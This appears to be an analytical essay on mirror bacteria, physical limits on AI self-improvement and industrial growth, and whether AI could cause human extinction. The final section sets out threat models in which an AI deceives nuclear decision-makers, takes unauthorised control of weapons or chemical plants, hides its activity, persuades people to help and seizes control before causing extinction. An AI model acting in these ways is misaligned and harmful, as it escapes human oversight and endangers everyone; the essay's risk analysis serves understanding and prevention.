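No mirror bacterium exists. Evolution can't turn ordinary life into mirror life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell from separate parts. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) estimated that a mirror cell was at least a decade away. *Danger in the mirror*, in *The Biologist*, gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

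### Why people expected no harm

*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm for mirror life in *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis. They proposed that mirror life could be a self-contained system that neither affected other life nor caught its diseases. The obvious reasons to expect this were that mirror bacteria would find little digestible food, they would lack the means to infect ordinary hosts, and established microbes would outcompete them.

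In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, for research that aimed to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

Adamala had been working towards mirror cells. In an interview reproduced by updategamers (2025), she recalls assuming that the immune system would somehow detect any invading molecule. Experts in immunology and ecology could have questioned this assumption, but they had regarded mirror cells as science fiction. The supposed limits were plausible guesses that few people had examined.

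In *Opening remarks* at a workshop on the subject, Smith (2025) quoted an earlier warning, a 1992 letter to *Science* which pointed out that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life. The mismatch that keeps mirror bacteria from using other organisms also protects the bacteria from attack.

### Food without handedness

Mirror bacteria couldn't digest most of the sugars and proteins around them, but many nutrients are achiral, with no handedness. Nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur are available as achiral ions, so carbon is the nutrient most likely to run short. In experiments, ordinary *E. coli* can grow well on achiral nutrients alone, so a mirror version should too.

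It is less certain that nature contains enough of such food. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, argue that there is enough, because *E. coli* can live on as little as 20 millionths of a gram of a suitable carbon source per litre, and soil, fresh water and animal tissues contain that much. Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that promotes discussion of the risks. Some microbes need only carbon dioxide and other simple chemicals, so a shortage of digestible sugar wouldn't limit their mirror versions.

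Critics reply that a mirror bacterium that can grow may still be unable to compete. According to unsigned slides on the National Academies' website, a soil bacterium, *Acinetobacter baylyi*, grew far worse in an experiment on mirror-image sugar and amino acids than on ordinary ones. The slides call this example extreme but describe a "huge growth defect" in mirror environments generally. But if the bacterium had no achiral food, the experiment would exaggerate the handicap a mirror bacterium would face in the wild.

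A modelling study published in 2026 also found that food would severely limit mirror microbes. According to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, the study concluded that they would need either a steady supply of mirror-image nutrients or a new way to feed themselves. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports that natural cells would outcompete them. Other researchers said the study might underestimate the danger. The study's conclusion must depend heavily on how much achiral food is available and on whether mirror bacteria could evolve to eat anything else. Some ordinary bacteria can live on mirror-image glucose, although this sugar is rare in nature, and *E. coli* has evolved in the laboratory to use mirror-image amino acids.

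Cooper and Sweere accept that mirror bacteria would probably grow more slowly than their rivals. They argue that this might not matter if mirror bacteria died much less often.

### Infection without the usual weapons

To infect people, ordinary germs use molecules that fit human ones. Both sides agree that mirror versions of these molecules mostly wouldn't work, but Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria might not need them. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it couldn't, even a species without molecules suited to infecting people might multiply until it killed its host.

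The immune system first detects bacteria with receptors that bind to common bacterial molecules, nearly all of which are handed. Certain cells then cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies.

Those experiments used separate molecules, not whole cells. The claim that a mirror bacterium would evade most of the immune system is an inference from them, and the claim that it would often be lethal is a further one. The biologist Zhu (2025), who makes mirror-image molecules, points out that a whole bacterium also contains glycans, complex carbohydrates whose handedness is less uniform. These might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror-image proteins or DNA do alone.

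Some defences don't depend on handedness. The critic's slides note that many of the body's small antibacterial proteins work largely through their electric charge. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine against the anthrax bacterium, whose outer coat naturally contains mirror-image amino acids. The vaccine produced antibodies without help from T cells, which normally strengthen the response. The paper concludes that mammals would not be completely defenceless, though depending on this kind of response for survival would not be ideal.

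Cooper and Sweere acknowledge such exceptions. They say the outcome depends on whether the immune system's parts work in parallel or in series. If three defences each normally kill a third of the invaders and two fail, the last still kills a third. But if killing takes three successive steps and each now works only a tenth of the time, the whole process works one time in a thousand. The immune system has both arrangements, and nobody knows how they would combine against a mirror bacterium.

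Rare inherited immune disorders give some idea of what mirror infections could do to people. Some patients can't respond properly to the signals of infection, and others can't display pieces of bacteria to their T cells. Cooper and Sweere report that at least 40 percent of people with either kind of disorder die despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably disable more of the immune system than these disorders. But these patients are infected by ordinary germs, which grow faster in human tissue than mirror bacteria would and have virulence factors that work in humans.

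The slides suggest that the most plausible mirror pathogen would resemble the bacteria that cause hospital infections, and question whether it would be a catastrophic threat. Some existing antibiotics are achiral and should still work, but antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection.

### Viruses, predators and competitors

The best-supported part of the warning concerns bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Cooper and Sweere call them the most common cause of bacterial death. A phage reproduces by getting a bacterium to copy the phage's genes, but a mirror cell's machinery couldn't read them. This is an inference, but experiments have shown that the enzymes that read and copy DNA work on only one handedness.

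The evidence on predators is weaker. Many single-celled organisms eat bacteria. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria would probably evade many predators, but in their fuller discussion they write only that the bacteria "may be" resistant. According to the technical report published with their article, biologists don't fully understand how any of these organisms finds and kills its prey. The critic points out in the slides that many predators eat indiscriminately, and that some have enzymes for bacterial cell walls that can handle amino acids of both kinds. Cooper and Sweere reply that a predator could swallow a mirror bacterium and still be unable to digest its large molecules.

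Mirror molecules last longer in nature than ordinary ones. Researchers could still detect mirror-image DNA a year after adding it to pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted only a day. But a mirror cell would also have to survive heat, cold and drying, and its reversed handedness would give it little protection from these.

Other microbes might attack mirror bacteria with natural antibiotics, but many of these have to fit a target of a particular handedness. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* supports the idea that some would bind less well to mirror targets, though its evidence comes from computer models. Other microbes could also compete for the same achiral food, and reversed handedness would not protect mirror bacteria from that competition.

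Food and predators have to be considered together. In a stable population of ordinary bacteria, births equal deaths. Suppose that mirror bacteria in the same place divided at a fraction g of the ordinary rate and died at a fraction m of the ordinary rate. They would increase if

g > m

For example, if phages and predators caused 80 percent of ordinary deaths and mirror bacteria escaped both, m would be 0.2. Mirror bacteria could then spread while dividing just over a fifth as fast as their rivals. If predators caused half of that 80 percent and ate mirror bacteria just as readily, m would be 0.6, and mirror bacteria would have to divide three times as fast to spread.

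These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real values. A sound limit argument would have to show that m is larger than g even under the assumptions most favourable to mirror bacteria.

If mirror bacteria became established in soil and water, they would remain a source of infection there, so neither the virulence trade-off nor isolation would protect people. The bacteria might also kill crops. Releasing mirror-image phages would probably not eliminate them, because a predator that depends on one kind of prey usually dies back when that prey becomes scarce. In The Debrief, Hanks quotes the technical report's assessment that such phages have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

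### Two extrapolations

Early confidence that natural limits would contain mirror bacteria relied on rules about ordinary organisms, which may not hold for a cell with reversed chemistry. For example, germs usually need special molecules to infect a host, but they need these partly because they usually face a working immune system, which mirror bacteria might evade. The present alarm is also based on extrapolation from separate mirror molecules and patients with immune disorders to whole mirror cells living in soil and animals.

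Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. This means that the known limits don't exclude a disaster, not that one is likely. The biochemist Michael Kay, one of the signatories, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there isn't enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

Life's survival so far is little evidence that mirror bacteria would be safe, because as far as anyone knows, none has ever existed naturally. Zhu raises the possibility that mirror organisms have always existed unnoticed. Finding some would be reassuring, much as cosmic rays are reassuring about colliders, but a natural mirror microbe adapted to one unusual habitat would be little evidence about the safety of mirror *E. coli*.

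### Whether to wait for better evidence

Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They want funders to refuse to support attempts, but they don't want new restrictions on most research into mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

Zhu thinks it is too early for moratoria on basic research. He proposes waiting until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, and treating that as a checkpoint. Making a mirror version would be much harder, so he expects there would still be time to regulate. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in their RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They argue, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the same title, that there would be few reliable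 warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. But they started from the experts' assessment of the danger, so their study is not independent evidence for it.

In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion and does not claim a consensus. Participants disagreed about the threat, and one said that significant evidence needed to assess it was lacking. They listed basic open questions, including how quickly the immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild. The bioethicist Alta Charo told them that a moratorium without criteria for ending it amounts to a prohibition.

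Charo also reported that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had called, at least in a draft, for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, though there was no way to enforce one. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board urged creating a global forum to develop rules and clarify red lines, according to ECOticias. According to KZ24's Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers thought reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect cells.

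National governments have been slower to act. In July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. By October, RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* was reporting that US government documents mentioned mirror organisms and that the White House might be preparing restrictions on dangerous biological research.

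## Physical limits on the growth of AI

Some researchers expect AI to help produce more AI, either by designing better successors or by running factories that build more factories. They fear that this growth could become too fast for people to control. Sceptics answer that AI needs electricity, chips, data and time, and that the supply of each is limited.

### The feared acceleration

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". AI companies have since handed much of the work of building AI to AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the approved code at the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.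 The share of Anthropic's research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These are the company's own figures.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might make people more likely to lose control. Chan and colleagues explain that people who no longer do the research may lose the skills they need to notice problems. Fast progress would also leave little time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought expects decisions to come much faster than human institutions can handle.

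Writers define an intelligence explosion in different ways. Chan and colleagues define it as years of progress happening in months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI's abilities becoming infinite in a finite time. A natural limit could easily rule out infinite growth and still allow a decade's progress in a year.

### The least energy a computation needs

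In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Landauer's bound follows from the second law of thermodynamics, so it is as firm as any limit in physics.

Computers still use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit of information. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Each operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum at room temperature. Newer chips are more efficient, but far from enough to close the gap. If efficiency doubled every two years from the H100's level, chips would reach the limit in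 about 36 years.

The human brain is far from the bound too. It runs on about 20 watts, and its synapses pass on about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, so each signal uses at least seven million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Since 20 watts is enough for human intelligence, a data centre that used 946 megawatts, about as much as the largest one today, could power 47 million brains.

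Landauer's bound also doesn't determine how many bits a computer has to erase to solve a problem. A better algorithm might need to erase only a thousandth as many. In principle, a computer could even avoid the bound by never erasing anything, although nobody has built a useful machine that works this way.

AI might stop improving long before it reaches this bound. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) lists several lower ceilings. For example, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another kind of program could do on the same chip. There may also be too little training data for some skills. But nobody knows how high these ceilings are, and Ord doesn't claim that any of them is close to human ability.

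### Power, chips, data and time

AI is much closer to running short of electricity and chips than to reaching fundamental physical limits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. The world generates an average of about 3.5 million megawatts of electricity, roughly 3,700 times as much. If a data centre of that size doubled its power use every year, it would need all of the world's electricity within 12 years.

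The stock of AI chips has been growing even faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by about 150,000. If chips became no more efficient, 150,000 times the chips in Colossus 2 alone would use 40 times as much electricity as the world now generates. Growth therefore can't continue at this rate for a decade without much more efficient chips or a huge expansion of electricity generation. This argument for a limit is sound, but it is compatible with several more years of rapid growth.

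Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by letting AI attempt a task, checking the result automatically and training on the successes. This method works less well in biology, where checking a result may require a slow and expensive experiment.

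Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve existing models in the meantime, and more efficient training could shorten that time, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either can help.

Slow physical processes don't necessarily make people safer, because they can hold back defence more than attack. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

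### Why sceptics expect progress to slow

Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Bloom and colleagues (2020), for example, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If one essential part of research can't go any faster, speeding up the rest achieves less and less.

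He adds that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, programs have needed exponentially more computation for steady gains in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength.

Ord's paper contains a partial reply to the chess example. Elo is a logarithmic scale where every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows which scale better represents intelligence, so the shape of the curve can't show whether intelligence is growing slowly. Thorstad's points about ideas and bottlenecks don't depend on the choice of scale, and they are harder to answer.

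In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Some recent evidence supports their view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

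This is a reasonable forecast for hospitals and banks, but it is based on how people behave, not on a law of nature. It applies least to the companies that build AI, because they can use a new model in their own research immediately, without waiting for others to adopt it.

### Improving the software without new hardware

People who take an intelligence explosion seriously argue that even if chips are scarce, better software can get more out of existing ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On the same hardware, that has the same effect as having 700 times as many chips.

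Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, base their argument on the fact that a company can deploy a better program almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as it does now, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. More efficient software would let the same chips support even more.

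Forethought also weighs this growing workforce against the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues summarise the balance with a number, r, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles once. Once AI does all the research, progress slows down if r is below 1 and speeds up if r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else held AI back, AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. They say that the data are limited and the model is highly simplified.

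Thorstad's bottleneck could still appear, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models. The limit is much weaker if small experiments can predict what will work at a large scale, but Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

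### How strong the feedback is now

Full automation hasn't happened yet, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps research enough to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration. Progress would then keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stopped growing.

Their test multiplies three quantities:

(gain in algorithms from research) × (gain in research from AI) × (gain in AI from algorithms) > 1

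Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause changes by 1 percent. The estimated gain in algorithms from research is 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The estimated gain in AI from algorithms is 6.5, using a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. The remaining quantity must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that an AI model one point higher on the index has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

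Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the true figure has been about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents. The feedback would then be about 60 percent as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. They conclude that such acceleration has not begun, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates disagree. If research effort triples each year and the 6.5 is right, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list give these thresholds:

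| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate, the threshold would be only 9 percent. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps organise the evidence, but its inputs are too uncertain to show whether AI research is now above or below the threshold.

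Even if an acceleration began, it might soon stop. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by only about half, and progress stalls until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, which would produce "growth spurts".

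AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. AI companies would then make rapid progress while the rest of the economy changed slowly, which would delay many of the benefits and dangers. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the same acceleration might extend to mathematics and programming in general, where answers are easy to check. AI could therefore still become much better at computer hacking.

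### The time each round takes

Many models of an intelligence explosion use the equation

dA/dt = kAᵖ

where A is the ability of AI and k is a constant. If p is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord points out that this treats improvement as continuous, whereas real AI improves in rounds. Somebody has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

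Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which the speed is infinite.

Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If every generation must last at least some fixed time, however short, growth can never become infinite, no matter how much each generation achieves. He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's best chip-printing machines could take decades.

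This is a good argument against infinite growth, but it does very little to rule out growth too fast for people to react to. Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so computers are 32 times as fast after nearly four years. Their speed then doubles every month, an increase of about 4,000-fold each year.

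A long generation time doesn't guarantee slow progress either. If each round took three months, there could be only four a year, but if each made the automated workforce ten times as productive, it would be 10,000 times as productive by the end of the year. To know whether people could keep up, we would also need a limit on how much a single round can achieve.

Ord expects growth to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, then settle into a fast exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

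### Factories that build factories

AI might also run the mines, power plants and factories it needs. If robots could build more robots and everything else required to make them, industry could grow without waiting for more human workers. Researchers at Forethought call this an industrial explosion. The world economy now takes more than 20 years to double. The researchers use fruit flies to show that physical things can multiply much faster.

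A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about ten days. Ord gives a formula that relates the time a population takes to double, D, to its generation time, T:

D = T / log₂(growth per generation)

If each generation of flies were 32 times as numerous as the last, the population would double every two days. So no law of physics prevents complicated machines that gather their own energy and materials from doubling in number in days.

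But a fly eats fruit and yeast, which already contain most of the molecules it needs, and it doesn't have to mine copper or make computer chips. Larger and more complex organisms also tend to reproduce more slowly. Fly-sized robots might join together to do the work of larger machines, but nobody has shown that they could. Engineers would also have to test the robots, and some faults in a living machine might appear only after weeks or months. The design would then improve much more slowly than the machines could reproduce.

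The flies are therefore only weak evidence about how fast an industrial economy can grow. A long construction time for factories does not rule out fast doubling either. Suppose a chip factory takes three years to build, and industry builds seven new factories for each existing one during those years. The number of factories then grows eightfold in three years, which means it doubles every year. Construction time matters much less if there are enough robots to build many factories at once.

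### When waste heat harms people before machines

An industry that kept doubling would eventually overheat the Earth, and it would harm people well before it had to stop. The table starts from today's 0.04 watts per square metre and assumes that heat from machines warms the Earth as much, watt for watt, as added carbon dioxide does (1.2 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide without feedbacks, 3 °C with them):

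| Doublings of energy use | Multiple of today's use | Heat released (W/m²) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 64 | 2.5 | 0.8 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 7 | 128 | 5 | 1.5 °C | 3.8 °C |
| 8 | 256 | 10 | 3 °C | 7.5 °C |
| 9 | 512 | 20 | 6 °C | 15 °C |
| 10 | 1,024 | 40 | 12 °C | 30 °C |

Warming the Earth by 10 °C would take about 340 times today's energy use with climate feedbacks and 850 times without them, or between eight and ten doublings. The largest figures are rough because feedbacks change as the Earth warms. At the 2 percent annual growth people are used to, reaching that level would take about three centuries. An industry that doubled every year would reach it in eight to ten years.

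The ocean would delay the warming. An extra 13 watts per square metre would heat the top 100 metres of water by only about 1 °C in the first year. That delay could make the problem worse, because industry could double several more times before people felt the full effect of the heat it was already producing.

Warming of 10 °C would be about as bad for people as burning all the fossil fuels, but machines would tolerate it much better. Computer chips often run at 80 °C or more, and a warmer planet would mainly make them harder to cool. The limit for machines might come near the tenth doubling, when the extra heat approached the 42 watts per square metre that could start a runaway greenhouse effect. Natural limits would therefore eventually stop industrial growth, but too late to protect people.

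Whoever controlled the machines could avoid this outcome. They could reflect another 4 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would cancel 13 watts per square metre of heat. They could also move industry into space or stop building. But the limit itself doesn't force anyone to do any of these things.

Solar power would avoid much of the heating, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but it would take up land. A panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity produces about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying 100 times today's energy use would take 50 million square kilometres of panels, which is a third of the Earth's land and about as much as people now use for crops and grazing.

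## Whether AI could get round the limits and cause human extinction

An industry that overheated the Earth would harm people as a side effect, but an AI that set out to kill everyone, or a person using AI to do it, could look for whichever natural limit was easiest to get round. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that researchers at Anthropic were warning that rogue AI could destroy humanity. According to the article, experts mainly worry that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

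In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report in which they tested such fears against physical limits.

### What RAND set out to test

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill everyone. They didn't ask whether AI would want to do this, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

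Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use a looser standard than RAND in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies ways AI could lead to the deaths of "all or almost all" humans. A disaster with a few million survivors could fit their taxonomy without disproving RAND's hypothesis.

The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend. A sound limit argument assumes the worst about a disaster wherever there is doubt, whereas RAND's hypothesis holds unless somebody shows that the disaster would cause extinction. This is a reasonable way to test confident predictions of doom, but the hypothesis could be true even if AI had a substantial chance of causing extinction.

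### Nuclear weapons

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in nuclear decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of nuclear systems without permission. The RAND team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

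Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads in total. If each burned 78 square kilometres, the area assumed for a 100-kiloton warhead in the soot estimates, the fires would cover about 940,000 square kilometres, or 0.6 percent of the world's land. The share of people killed would be larger because so many live in cities, but most land would escape the explosions. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if AI aimed the warheads at the places with the most fuel, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

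This limit depends on how many weapons countries choose to build. RAND's Edward Geist said on a panel covered by The Debrief that today's weapons probably couldn't cause extinction, but that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly would. In a discussion of the online post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, its writer agreed that different or more numerous weapons could make the risk significantly worse. The world had more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War, about six times as many as now.

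### Disease and the number of survivors

RAND took disease more seriously. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so AI would have to find another way to reach or kill them. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

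A disease that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If the minimum is 4,000, that would be 200 times as many survivors as needed. To reduce the population to 4,000, the disease would have to kill 99.99995 percent of people, leaving one survivor in 2 million.

Vermeer doesn't explain where the figure of a few thousand comes from, but it looks cautious as far as inbreeding is concerned. In an isolated group of N people who pair up at random, the share of genetic diversity left after t generations is

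(1 − 1/2N)ᵗ

After 20 generations, or about 500 years, a group of 4,000 would still have 99.7 percent of its genetic diversity, a group of 500 would have 98 percent, and a group of 50 would have 82 percent. Real groups lose diversity faster because some people have many children and others have none. A small group is also more vulnerable to bad luck, such as a failed harvest.

The survivors' prospects would also depend on where they were. If everyone caught the disease, a city of 10 million would have about 1,000 survivors, while a town of 10,000 would have one on average and a 37 percent chance of having none. Many of the 800,000 survivors would be alone, with no easy way to find one another, and much worse off than 200 working communities of 4,000 people. But the big cities by themselves would leave several groups large enough to start again, and any community that had kept the disease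 out would still have its families, tools and farms.

### Greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide

The RAND team judged that making ordinary climate change worse would not kill everyone, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. But industry can produce other greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, which is less than the amount of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

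The limited stock of fossil carbon limits how much burning it can heat the planet, but it does not limit heating by stronger greenhouse gases. Burning all 5,000 billion tonnes would release about 18,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 60,000 times the weight of 300 million tonnes of the stronger gases.

According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers call this scenario "a true extinction threat" and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that AI's role in it is unclear. So one of RAND's three cases may refute the hypothesis, another is unresolved, and only the nuclear case clearly supports it. Vermeer could still be right that AI would find it "very hard" to kill everyone, but in the greenhouse case the difficulty is mostly in organising the effort and keeping it secret.

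That difficulty is considerable, because somebody would have to run an enormous chemical operation without revealing its purpose or its effects on the climate. The oceans would also delay the warming, giving people time to shut the factories and perhaps to reflect some sunlight. Both responses assume that people still control the factories and have the means to act.

### What an AI would need

The RAND team identified four things an AI would need to do to cause extinction in any of these ways. It would have to aim for extinction and control the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep working after the people who maintained it had died, because it would need to take further action after the disaster. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all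 four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

The need to survive without people is a strong obstacle at present. The authors imagine an AI using drones to spread a disease, but note that the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Capable robots could weaken this obstacle. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although it expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings.

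It is less certain that an AI would need extinction as an explicit objective. RAND claims that extinction would have to be deliberate in the three scenarios its team studied. But people have wiped out many species without wanting to, by taking their land or their food. An AI could do the same to people by expanding its industry until the Earth overheated. It would still need to control physical systems and survive without people.

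### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected in a published reply that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligent AI would use only three methods that people already know about. Examining three methods can show that extinction is possible, but finding that none of them would work gives little evidence about other methods.

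The Observatory's main objection was that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take over. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could take control with similarly limited force, or by manipulating and paying people, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

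The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. The Netherlands had already been fighting an invading army for four days, and the bombing succeeded partly because that army was there to occupy the country. Germany also lost control of the Netherlands five years later. An AI would need some equivalent of the army and would have to keep control for much longer.

The point about time is stronger. Much of RAND's reassurance comes from how hard it would be to reach the last survivors before they can recover. If an AI had secure control, it would not need to reach them quickly. Suppose it somehow kept each generation half as large as the one before. A shortage of warheads, energy or hosts would not prevent this, and 8 billion people would dwindle to one after 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

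One reader replied that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since losing control of AI wouldn't make a nuclear weapon any deadlier, and RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but it also means that the study can't settle whether AI might cause extinction. The answer may depend mostly on whether AI can gain and keep control, and we can infer little about that from natural limits.

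The Observatory found the full report more worrying than Vermeer's summary. The report treats deception of nuclear decision-makers and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, even though neither would lead to extinction. The Observatory also thought RAND was too quick to assume that an AI would need capable robots to carry out a biological attack, when it might hire or deceive people instead. People could help start such an attack but would die before it was complete, so the fourth of RAND's requirements is harder to avoid.

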